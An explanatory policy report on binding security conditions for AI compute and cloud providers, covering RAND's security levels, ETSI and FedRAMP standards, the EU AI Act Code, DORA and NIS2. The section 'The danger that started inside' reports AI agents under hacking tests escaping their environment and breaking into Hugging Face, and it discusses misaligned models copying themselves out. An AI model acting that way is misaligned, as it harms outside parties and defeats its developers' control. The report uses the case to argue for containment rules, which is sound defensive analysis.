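# Binding security and rights conditions on AI compute and cloud providers

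## What compute providers are and what makes a condition binding

A compute provider is a company that owns or operates the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Some providers keep their machines for their own models, while cloud providers rent out computing, storage or software over a network. Governments in Europe, the United States and China are trying to set conditions on how these companies guard their buildings, whom they serve, what customers may do with the service, and whose equipment they install. A condition is binding if a public authority can enforce it with a fine, an order, or the loss of a licence or market access. A company's own promise to run its data centres securely, even a detailed one, is not binding in this sense.

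### From the chip to the user

The supply chain for AI compute starts with the designers of AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations that AI models need. Chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI.

A data-centre operator supplies the building, electricity, cooling and physical security that the chips need. Some operators install their own machines. Others offer colocation, which the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) defines as leasing out space, power, cooling and security to customers who install and manage their own servers. The company that controls physical access to the chips may therefore not be the company that owns them, which matters when writing rules on who may enter.

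The cloud provider comes next, offering the use of computing machines as a service. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliament research briefing, divides cloud services into three kinds, using a classification from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Infrastructure services give the customer raw processing, storage or networking, such as a virtual computer on which the customer installs an operating system. Platform services add tools for building and running the customer's own applications. Application services are finished software, such as office programs or videoconferencing.

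An AI developer rents or owns computing capacity for two jobs, training and inference. Training produces the model, a long list of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests from users, who often don't know whose data centre is being used. A small model can run on an ordinary computer, but training a large language model requires high-performance computing equipment, which a developer without a cloud provider would have to buy and maintain itself.

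In practice the links overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google operates at nearly every link. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25 per cent of AI compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it on chips it designed. Google divides this compute between its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, other internal uses and outside cloud customers.

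Other providers, known as "neoclouds", are younger companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius that specialise in AI work. Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, gives examples of how long the chain of providers can get. Oracle hired Crusoe to build capacity for OpenAI, and Google agreed to use CoreWeave's machines to deliver computing to OpenAI, a competitor of Google's. Brackett adds that neoclouds have yet to build a long record of security and reliability, and that customers desperate for scarce chips may not check security carefully before they sign.

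### Why regulators look at the provider

The basic argument is that computing power is easier to control than anything else in AI. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) points out that compute is physical and comes through a narrow supply chain, whereas algorithms and know-how leak. Her example is the Chinese firm DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with roughly the same performance.

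Regulators would pick the provider over the chip designer mostly because the provider has longer contact with the chip, even though chip design is also concentrated in a few companies. A designer sells a chip once and normally has little occasion to see it again, while a provider houses it for years at a known address and deals with the people who use it.

There are also few providers. Three non-EU companies control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the explanatory memorandum of the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a June 2026 proposal that would, among other things, set conditions for public cloud contracts. The three are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, known as hyperscalers because of their size. The share of EU providers fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there. The largest two,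 SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have about 2 per cent each.

Worldwide, the three are somewhat less dominant. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, put AWS at 26 per cent of cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Azure at 19 and Google Cloud at 16, for a total of 61 per cent (TelecomTV, *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, 2026). The European Commission's figures for the second quarter of 2024 total 67 per cent. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the three have lost some market share, and Synergy says neoclouds have eroded the share of established providers.

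Ownership of AI chips, by contrast, has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The revenue figures cover all cloud infrastructure, including plain storage and ordinary business computing, while Epoch AI counts AI accelerators, regardless of who uses them. Epoch AI's list includes Meta because it owns many accelerators, which it uses mostly for its own purposes. A rule that applied only to "cloud providers" could therefore miss Meta, unlike one that applied to all owners of accelerators.

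Concentration among compute providers is unlikely to go away soon, because the economics favour large ones. Data centres cost a great deal before they earn anything, and a large provider can spread that cost over many customers and services. Long contracts, proprietary formats and charges for moving data out also make it harder for customers to leave.

AI data centres are large, can't be moved quickly, and need a grid connection. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of roughly 1.5 million American homes. In Dublin, grid operators worried about overload imposed what amounted to a moratorium on new data-centre applications, and the European Commission cites reports that it stalled €8–10 billion of planned investment. This is decent evidence that a public body can stop a data centre if it controls something the data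 centre needs, although the Irish case had nothing to do with security.

Finally, the provider has a contract with each customer. Cloud services are metered, so the provider must track how much each account uses, and it can cut an account off. Some researchers have therefore proposed using cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries that check customers on the state's behalf, much as banks do.

Conditions on compute providers have limits. A provider can tell from a contract who its own customer is, but not who that customer's customers are, and some European telecoms companies, for example, have in effect become resellers of American cloud services. Efficiency gains also weaken the conditions over time. Egan cites research that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability halves about every eight months. On that trend, a capability that requires a giant site today would need an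 eighth of the compute in two years. Conditions on large sites would then still cover the newest models, but any particular capability would gradually fall outside them.

### Four dangers

People who argue for conditions on providers often have quite different dangers in mind, and a measure against one may do nothing about another.

The most familiar risk is theft, in which an intruder, or an employee with the right access, copies model weights or a customer's data. Attackers can act quickly. Brackett cites a test by the security firm Orca in which attackers used AWS keys within two minutes of their exposure on a public code site.

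Misuse by customers is a different problem because it can happen even when the provider's security works perfectly. A paying customer might use the service for something harmful, such as a cyberattack or unlawful surveillance. A foreign military might also rent chips that export law would stop it from buying. According to Egan, one aim of US policy is to deny China access to American and allied compute that would confer military advantages or strengthen authoritarian regimes.

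A foreign government could also obtain data from a provider or cut off its service. According to the European Commission, the large providers answer to countries whose laws apply beyond their borders and can compel a company to hand over data, and a unilateral decision abroad could interrupt a service on which European users depend. Either could happen without a break-in or customer misuse, because the provider would be obeying its own government.

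The last threat is tampered equipment. A chip, server or network device may arrive with a hidden function, or its maker may keep a software update channel that could later deliver malicious code. Inspecting a device gives limited assurance about future updates, so governments sometimes assess the supplier instead of the product. They label a supplier "high-risk" if they consider it open to influence by a foreign state.

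Part of the argument over "sovereign" cloud services comes from confusing these dangers. Brackett objects to policies that begin with location requirements, and says the debate dwells on what providers can see when it should focus on keeping adversaries out. The Commission holds that technical certification cannot settle concerns about sovereignty. These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different dangers. Brackett is right about theft, since keeping servers in Europe does little to stop a thief with a stolen key. The Commission is right about foreign shutdown, because even excellent encryption of a connection does little against an order to suspend the account. But a location rule would not necessarily prevent such a shutdown, since an American company still owns its data centre in Frankfurt.

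### Security conditions and rights-based conditions

A security condition protects the service and what customers store on it. For example, it might require the provider to restrict and record which of its staff can access the machines that hold a model's weights.

A rights-based condition protects the people a service affects, even if they have no contract with the provider and have never heard of it. For example, it could require a provider to refuse or end storage for a system that records a whole population's phone calls without lawful authority. A provider could host such a system securely and pass every security audit.

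Security conditions and rights conditions can conflict. Brackett's account of a trustworthy cloud includes protecting customers from excessive access by the provider. This protection limits what the provider can see of its customers' activities, but checking compliance with a rights condition requires someone to examine them. An inspector can test a lock by visiting the building, but finding out whether stored recordings are unlawful requires knowing what they are, who made them and under what authority.

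### The five parts of a binding condition

Any binding condition has a legal hook, an addressee, a standard, a means of verification and a sanction. The hook is the existing power on which the condition rests. Governments rarely have a law made for AI data centres, so they borrow from one of these:

- Sector supervision: a regulator that already oversees an industry extends its rules to that industry's suppliers, as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act does with cloud providers that serve banks and other financial firms.
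- Procurement: the state, as a buyer, writes the condition into its contracts, and a company that dislikes it can decline and lose the business.
- Export licensing: a government allows controlled goods such as advanced chips to leave the country only under a licence, and attaches terms to the licence.
- Product-market rules: an authority sets requirements for anything on sale in its territory, which is how the EU's AI Act treats AI systems, though that act does not address computing.
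- Contract: the provider's agreement with a customer forbids certain uses and allows suspension, which gives the provider a power and gives a public authority one only if it is a party or a statute prescribes the clause.

Procurement can change what a provider sells. The European Commission attributes some of the American providers' particularly secure services to the strict requirements of US government contracts, beginning with the Central Intelligence Agency's $600 million award to AWS in 2013.

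This example illustrates the other four parts. Suppose a country wants AI accelerators kept only in audited, access-controlled halls. Everything in the right-hand column is invented.

| Part | What it settles | The invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal hook | Which power the authority is using | An infrastructure act lets the cybersecurity agency set security duties for data centres |
| Addressee | Who has to comply | The company that controls entry to the hall, whoever owns the chips |
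| Standard | What counts as compliance | In halls with 1,000 or more accelerators: two staff at every entry, a year of door logs, a list of every chip by serial number |
| Verification | Who checks, and how | An auditor with the agency's accreditation visits yearly without notice, compares lists with racks and logs, and reports to the agency |
| Sanction | What a breach costs | A daily fine after 30 days; after six months, an order to switch off the hall |

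Without a legal basis for the condition, the first operator fined would challenge the fine in court and win, because the agency had no power to impose it. The agency could still publish the text as advice. Operators who already planned to guard their data halls would follow it, but others could ignore it.

If a rule about where chips should be doesn't name who must comply, each company involved can deny responsibility. The colocation operator can say that the chips belong to its tenant, the tenant can say that it doesn't control access to the building, and the company renting the machines from the tenant can say that it has never been inside. This could realistically happen under arrangements like the one between Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI.

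A poorly drawn definition of who is covered can do nearly as much damage as having no definition. The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses have to go through to reach customers, and uses numerical thresholds to identify them. AWS and Azure do not meet the thresholds, although the Commission considers them the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. The Commission therefore had to open market investigations in November 2025 to bring them under the Act another way. It reached a preliminary view in June 2026. A year after the investigations opened, the final decision was still some weeks away, according to two unnamed people cited in *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech*, from the Singapore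 broadcaster CNA.

Suppose instead that the rule had no such standard and required only "appropriate" access control. The auditor thinks one guard is too few, but the operator has a consultant's letter stating that one guard is normal for the industry. The agency would struggle to defend a fine because nobody had spelled out the requirement.

Without verification, the agency has only a form the operator sends in each year stating that it complies. This gap is worse for model weights than for most valuables, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The agency might not learn about a weak door until the stolen model turned up somewhere else, and possibly not even then.

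If a rule carries no sanction, auditors can accurately report that a data hall is badly guarded and then report the same thing a year later. A less obvious failure is a sanction that the authority has but would never use. If the hall also runs services for hospitals or the tax office, shutting it down would hurt them first, and switching costs would keep them from moving quickly to another provider. The concentration that makes providers convenient to regulate therefore also makes the heaviest penalties less credible. In the invented rule, the daily fine is probably a stronger incentive to comply than the shutdown order, but it would have to be large to matter to a company like AWS, which took in almost $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

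## Technical security standards for AI data centres, written before the law requires them

The invented access rule only worked because its standard was precise enough for an auditor to check. An agency may need years to write such a standard from scratch, so it often points to a document that engineers have already produced. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. A statute, licence or contract requires everyone subject to it to follow a named outside document. A committee's advice on door controls can become a legal duty this way without any change to its wording.

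The drafter of a law that cites a technical standard has to choose between one dated edition and whichever edition is newest. Citing a dated edition keeps the legal duty stable, but the duty becomes outdated. Citing the newest edition avoids this, but it lets the standards committee change the law without a parliamentary vote.

Some governments write the advice with this later step in mind. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and the government intended from the start to use it in developing a global standard.

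### RAND's five security levels

The most influential grading of protection for model weights comes from RAND, a US research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues began with the attackers. They listed 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each matched to a stronger attacker:

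- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who look for easy targets.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and a company's own insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state cyber agencies.
- SL5: the operations to which those agencies give top priority.

Many of the measures for the middle levels are basic but important. A developer gathers all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reduces the number of people with access, and hires outsiders to try to steal them. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' laptops.

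Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started turning SL5 into requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. Their first draft, from March 2026, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, a budget of up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of anything public.

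The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where a machine can access the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. The link out of the enclave is physically too slow to carry the weights away in any useful time. In a hypothetical case where the weights take up two terabytes and the link carries 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who had beaten every other defence would still need about 230 days to copy them.

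The slow link also hinders legitimate work. Developers who train one model across several sites have to move large amounts of data between them, and the draft requires anything above the limit to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible.

Much of the rest concerns the building and the chips. Entrances have double doors that admit one person at a time, and shielding stops equipment from leaking readable radio signals. Nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone. The accelerators should be able to protect a model even from the computer that hosts them, which today's commercial chips do only in part. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's processor. Commercial security designs also generally don't cover physical attacks on the hardware.

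None of this is binding, and legislators can't determine from the levels which models should meet which level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report that applies the same method to the know-how behind models, states explicitly that its levels are conditional, describing the protection a given secret probably needs against a given attacker. A law that cited SL4 would still have to name the models it covers, which is probably the harder political decision.

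### ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms

RAND is a research institute, whereas ETSI is one of three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises, with more than 900 members, including companies, governments and universities. In June 2026 ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 033, a technical specification for the platforms on which developers train and run models. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) covers machines in data centres and at smaller "edge" sites, and is written for the people who design them.

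In ETSI's documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a designer can ignore a "should" and still claim to conform. The split matters a good deal in this specification:

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Shared accelerators | No customer can use or reach another customer's share of the chip | Separation in the hardware, not only in software |
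| Integrity | A secure boot process that checks the system's software at start-up | A check that nobody has altered the model before it answers requests |
| Logging | Logs of events that concern models and data, closed to unauthorised readers | Protection against anyone changing an entry afterwards |
| Network | No remote access for accounts with full administrator rights | Detection of intrusions and abnormal traffic |

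Isolation matters because one accelerator can serve several customers at once, each with a slice of its processing power and memory. If the barrier between slices fails, one customer might read another's model. ETSI prefers barriers that use circuits dedicated to a single customer, but it also accepts barriers provided by software.

Confidential computing protects a model while it is running. Encryption protects a model on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt the model to run it, and an administrator with enough privileges might copy it at that moment. ETSI describes a procedure to prevent this. The host computer sets up a sealed area and measures its own software to check that it is genuine. The accelerator does the same and sends its measurement to the host, which verifies it. The two can then agree on a secret key and encrypt everything that passes between them. Afterwards,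 only the customer who owns the sealed area can see inside it, which excludes even the provider's administrators.

That would be a strong protection for weights on rented machines, but ETSI put the procedure in an informative annex. The binding text requires isolated environments for processing but does not specify the method. A regulator that only cited TS 104 033 would therefore require secure boot and separate slices, but not necessarily confidential computing or tamper-proof logs. It could make chosen recommendations mandatory by adding one sentence.

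ETSI also took the threat analysis "without change" from its *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), so the list of threats was more than three years old when the specification was published. ETSI's announcement presents the specification as support for compliance with rules such as the EU's AI Act, but in the document itself ETSI disclaims any warranty that it conforms to any law. Such disclaimers are routine, but this one matters to providers that hope the specification will settle their legal duties.

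### FedRAMP High

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the US government's cloud programme, is much further along because the government buys the services it covers. It dates from 2011, and federal agencies have to use it for cloud services, except for private clouds that run entirely inside federal facilities. FedRAMP's *Important Considerations* reserves High, the strictest baseline, for the most sensitive unclassified data, such as police, emergency and health records, whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm.

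The High baseline contains 410 controls, against 323 for Moderate and 156 for Low, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Revision 5 Explained*. A control is a single requirement, for example on failed log-in attempts, wireless access or training staff to recognise an insider threat. The controls come from SP 800-53, a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an addition to the same catalogue, so a provider with FedRAMP High wouldn't have to start again.

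FedRAMP also specifies who checks compliance. Under the rules it issued in June (FedRAMP, 2026), an applicant for the top class must supply an assessment that a recognised independent assessor finished within the previous three months. If the applicant uses the newer 20x route, it also needs at least four automated tests for every key security indicator and a way to show 18 months of results. Providers hire their own assessors, which is a weakness, although they can choose only from those FedRAMP recognises.

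Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that providers used to have one hour to report any security incident, but that the deadline now depends on the incident's severity and the system's class. Providers have 15 minutes to report a serious incident in a top-class system and one business day to report a minor one in the lowest classes.

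A provider without the certificate loses federal work, so the sanction is commercial. But FedRAMP certifies a particular cloud offering, not the whole company. A provider could run a certified service for the Department of Justice and rent an adjacent, uncertified hall to an AI developer.

FedRAMP High appeals to rule drafters because it already has a text, assessors and companies that comply. The US AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation of January 2025, used it for data centres abroad, whereas the EU's own cloud certification scheme remains unfinished. But FedRAMP's 2026 rules renamed High as Class D, and FedRAMP will accept no new applications on the older route, Rev5, after 11 June 2027. *Propelling Change* (FedRAMP, 2026) gives opening dates for the 20x route only for Classes A to C. A foreign law or ten-year contract that requires "FedRAMP High" now cites a retired label, and someone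 will have to decide what the requirement means.

### How the EU made model security a legal duty

In the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the duty came first and the detail followed. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They have to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. "Adequate" has the same defect as "appropriate" in the invented rule.

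The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) supplies much of the missing content. A developer that signs the Code first sets a "Security Goal" stating which attackers it intends to withstand. RAND also starts there, though the Code has no numbered levels. The other measures depend on the goal. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they include preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased weights and defending against insiders.

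METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives more concrete examples in a sample framework for developers, such as encrypting the weights and limiting unmonitored internal access to them. The protections for unreleased weights no longer apply if the model is weaker than one whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense because a thief could download the better model instead.

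The Code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a developer may refuse to sign and prove by other means that it meets the Act. But refusing is risky, because the developer must then persuade the Commission that its own interpretation of "adequate" is good enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from developers of the most advanced models. The Code is not law but has legal weight, though it is tied to the Act more loosely than it would be if fully incorporated by reference.

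The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, require access to a model or order a recall, and the Act also provides for fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to demand information is probably the most useful for security, because the Commission can ask which attackers a developer's Security Goal covers, who can access the weights and what the last outside test found. A recall would do little to fix poor security at a data centre and would not help once the weights had been stolen.

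All these duties fall on the company that develops the model. The Act gives the Commission no power to fine a data-centre operator for poor physical security. Suppose a developer trains its model in a rented hall in Norway. The developer owes the Commission adequate protection of the physical infrastructure, but the landlord controls access to the building. The developer therefore has to write the protection into the lease, with a right to audit the hall, a list of people who may enter and perhaps a clause requiring the platform to conform to TS 104 033. If the landlord breaks the lease, the developer can sue the landlord, but the Commission can still act only against the developer.

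How well this indirect route works depends on the developer's bargaining power. Microsoft or Google can dictate terms to a small landlord, but a young developer looking for scarce chips can't, and Brackett's warning about customers who sign without checking applies to such a developer. Where one company builds both the model and the data centre, as Google does, the duty applies to the data centre directly.

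### Whether to write standards early

The best argument for early standards is that some security measures have to be designed into buildings and chips from the start. Thiergart and colleagues deliberately began with the requirements that take longest to meet. Shielding has to go into the walls, and a chip designer needs years to add a security feature. A customer who asks for one after the chip's design is final will get it in a later generation, if at all. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Six months is plausible for a data centre designed for SL5, but hardly for an ordinary one.

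The argument is weaker for measures that a provider can change with a software update. Rules on log formats or reporting deadlines are easy to add later, and an early version may be wrong. FedRAMP had a single one-hour reporting deadline for years before deciding that the deadline should depend on an incident's severity. If the one-hour deadline had been in a statute, Congress would have had to amend it.

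Another worry is that incumbents write the rules. They are certainly involved: Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others. But the SL5 draft would be hard on the industry, since it would cut laboratories off from the internet and might end training across several sites. Strict rules can still suit large companies if the cost keeps rivals out, and a new cloud provider would find 410 controls harder to afford than incumbents would. A partial remedy is to have outside experts chair the working groups, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others did for the EU Code.

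The case for early standards looks strong for buildings and chips, but fairly weak for lists of threats. A sensible law would set the building and chip standards before construction starts, and cite threat lists that somebody has a duty to update.

### The danger that started inside

An incident in July 2026 showed how quickly a list of threats can become outdated. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that run commands and pursue a task with little supervision. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The attack came from machines that OpenAI was using legitimately, and nobody had stolen OpenAI's model weights.

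The standards above deal mostly with outsiders trying to break in and dishonest staff trying to steal something. Containment, which means preventing a running model from acting outside the environment its developer assigned to it, gets much less attention. ETSI's isolation rules protect customers on the same chip from each other. TS 104 033 requires a platform to exchange data only with authorised parties. If applied strictly, this rule might have blocked the agents, but ETSI placed it under data protection and only recommends controlling abnormal traffic. Under FedRAMP's new definition, a provider must report an incident that affects federal customers' data or is likely to, so an attack from a certified cloud on an unrelated company might not count.

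Thiergart and colleagues name misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, as a kind of insider threat, but leave measures specific to them for a later version. They expect defences against states to overlap heavily with defences against such models. This is right for the sealed network, since agents with no outside connection can't attack anyone outside. But the slow link, which keeps terabytes of weights from leaving, may not stop an intrusion that needs only a few kilobytes of commands. Among these documents, the EU Code comes closest to covering this case, because its insider measures can extend to a model that tries to copy itself out, though an agent that stays where it is and attacks an outsider doesn't fit that description well.

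A short containment rule for the hypothetical data hall could bar machines that run tests on agents from connecting to any outside address not on an approved list. It would also require the operator to log every blocked attempt and be able to cut the connection immediately. The operator controls the network equipment, so it could do this without looking inside the model. But only the developer knows which machines are running such tests, so the rule would have to bind both.

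## Supervision of cloud providers under EU and UK financial and cybersecurity law

A containment rule for machines that test AI agents would need an authority with the right to enter a data centre and examine its network. EU financial supervisors already have this right over 19 technology companies, including AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud. Lawmakers created it because banks had moved much of their computing to the cloud, so one provider's failure could stop payments at many banks at once. The law had little to do with AI, but it already imposes binding duties on companies that own a large share of the world's AI compute.

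### DORA and the 19 critical providers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies in the EU. It sets terms for their contracts with technology providers, including cloud providers of any size. If a service supports one of a bank's critical or important functions, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights to enter, inspect and audit the provider, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The contract must also require the provider to take part in tests in which experts imitate real attackers, and to keep the service running for an adequate period if the bank leaves.

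The most important providers also come under direct oversight by three EU authorities: EBA for banks, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets. To choose them, the authorities first collected the registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Under DORA, the authorities must consider how much damage a large failure at a provider would do, how important its customers are, how far they rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. The provider has six weeks to respond to the assessment, and oversight must start within a month of its designation as critical.

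The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. PwC Legal and RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* between them give all 19 names:

- Cloud and software: AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP.
- Data centres: Equinix and InterXion.
- Telecoms: Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange.
- IT services: Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services.
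- Financial data and software: Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG Data and Risk.

Equinix and InterXion lease space for other companies' servers, so DORA reaches some of the data-centre companies that the Commission can't fine under the AI Act. No neocloud is on the list, and neither is OpenAI or Anthropic, probably because the criteria measure importance to finance. A provider can apply to join, though a neocloud would probably have little reason to unless it wanted to reassure banks.

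DORA also bars financial companies from using a critical provider based outside the EU unless the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. For the first 19 designated providers, that period ended in November 2026. This is one of DORA's firmest conditions because the ban applies automatically, without a finding of poor security.

### What the lead overseer can demand

Each critical provider's lead overseer is the authority responsible for the financial companies that hold the most assets among the provider's customers. The EBA therefore leads if most of those assets belong to banks. A joint team of EU and national supervisors helps the lead overseer, and the providers pay for the oversight through fees.

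The lead overseer assesses risk management, incident reporting, testing, the physical security of data centres, and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. It can ask for contracts, audit reports and incident records. A provider may decline a "simple request", but it must answer a formal decision.

Inspectors can enter any of the provider's business premises and seal rooms or records during the inspection. They normally give notice, but they can arrive without it in an emergency or if a warning would defeat the purpose of the inspection. If the provider resists, the inspectors must tell it that national authorities could make its financial customers end their contracts with it.

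The lead overseer's powers are narrower outside the EU, where the American providers have their headquarters. It can enter premises there only if the provider consents and the foreign authority, once notified, does not object. It can't seal anything or summon staff for explanations. If it can't get in, it has to rely on the documents it has and take the lack of an inspection into account in its recommendations. Inspectors could therefore see a well-guarded data centre in Frankfurt but not the Seattle office where managers decide who gets administrator access to its machines.

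The inspections also cover only systems that serve financial customers or contribute to that service. A separate data-centre hall where an AI developer trains its models would normally fall outside them. But if the same log-in system controlled both that hall and the systems serving financial customers, inspectors could examine it, and any improvement they obtained would protect the AI developer too.

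### Why the findings are recommendations

Within three months of an inspection, the lead overseer issues recommendations, which can cover encryption, software patches, contract terms or subcontractors. The overseer can recommend against hiring a subcontractor from outside the EU if the work concerns a critical function and the arrangement poses a clear and serious risk to financial stability. For example, Google's lead overseer could advise it on these grounds not to run a bank's payment system on CoreWeave's machines.

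Under DORA, a cloud provider may refuse to follow its overseer's recommendations. Financial supervisors get much of their authority from licensing firms such as banks, but cloud providers don't need a financial licence. EU case law also limits how much discretion lawmakers can give to EU agencies, which probably discouraged a general power to issue orders to technology companies. DORA instead leaves enforcing these recommendations to the authorities that already supervise the provider's financial customers. Most of these are national bodies, but the European Central Bank supervises the most significant banks.

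The provider has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it won't follow them. If it doesn't reply or its explanation is inadequate, the lead overseer must publish its name and the nature of the problem, unless publication would endanger markets or do disproportionate damage. National authorities tell the affected banks about the risks, and the banks must take them into account. If a bank does too little, its supervisor can, as a last resort, order it to stop using all or part of the service until the provider has dealt with the risks. The supervisor can also require the bank to end the contract.

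Suppose a lead overseer finishes an inspection on 1 March and finds that contractors can enter a provider's server halls without an escort. The overseer must issue its recommendations by 1 June, and the provider must answer by 31 July. If the provider refuses to follow them and a national authority warns a bank on 1 August, the authority could order the bank to suspend its use of the service by 30 September. In practice the authority would need longer, because it must first judge whether the bank's own precautions are enough, then give the bank time to adjust its contracts and carry out its exit plan.

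The bank may also be fined for its own breaches of DORA. Member states set the amounts, and DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, found that their maximum fines differ considerably. The same weakness at the same provider could therefore cost a bank much more in one country than in another.

### What the daily penalty covers

DORA lets the lead overseer impose financial penalties on a provider, but only for obstructing oversight. This covers withholding information after a formal decision, resisting an investigation or inspection, and failing to report what it has done about the overseer's recommendations. The provider has at least 30 days to comply. If it does not, the overseer must impose a daily penalty for up to six months.

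The formula on EUR-Lex allows up to 1 per cent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. For a provider with a turnover of €100 billion:

- Average daily turnover: €100 billion ÷ 365 = about €274 million.
- Maximum daily penalty: 1 per cent of €274 million = about €2.74 million.
- Maximum total: €2.74 million × 182 days = about €500 million.

The maximum penalty is always 1 per cent of half a year's turnover, or about half a per cent of a full year's. That is a real cost, but a company could decide to pay it rather than reveal something worse.

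The penalty clause doesn't make clear whose turnover counts. It refers to the turnover of the critical provider, and the company on the list is Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl, a subsidiary in Luxembourg. The designation criteria explicitly cover the whole group's services, but the penalty clause has no such wording. Amazon could argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts, which would make the maximum penalty much smaller.

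More seriously, the penalty doesn't apply when a provider doesn't follow the recommendations. A provider that admits the inspectors, hands over its files and truthfully reports that it has changed nothing could avoid paying anything.

### NIS2 and fines for poor security

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, partly closes this gap. It puts security duties directly on medium-sized and large cloud and data-centre companies, whoever their customers are. National authorities can fine companies that fail to meet these duties.

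In October 2024 the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 to give cloud and data-centre providers the same rules across the EU, rather than leave the detail to 27 national laws as a directive normally does. It requires a provider to control staff access, check its suppliers, keep backups, manage encryption and protect the perimeter of its buildings, among other things. Some of these requirements apply only where appropriate or feasible, but a provider that skips one has to record its reasons, which an auditor can then dispute.

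The implementing regulation requires cloud providers to report any complete outage that lasts more than 30 minutes. It also requires data-centre operators to report any compromise of physical access to a site, even if no machine stops working. The data-centre requirement comes close to the hypothetical access rule for AI data halls, since someone who walks into a hall and copies a model may cause no outage.

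NIS2 requires member states to set the maximum fine for large companies at no less than €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It counts the turnover of the whole undertaking to which the company belongs, so Amazon could not argue that only its subsidiary's turnover counts. For a group with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be at least €2 billion, four times the most that DORA allows.

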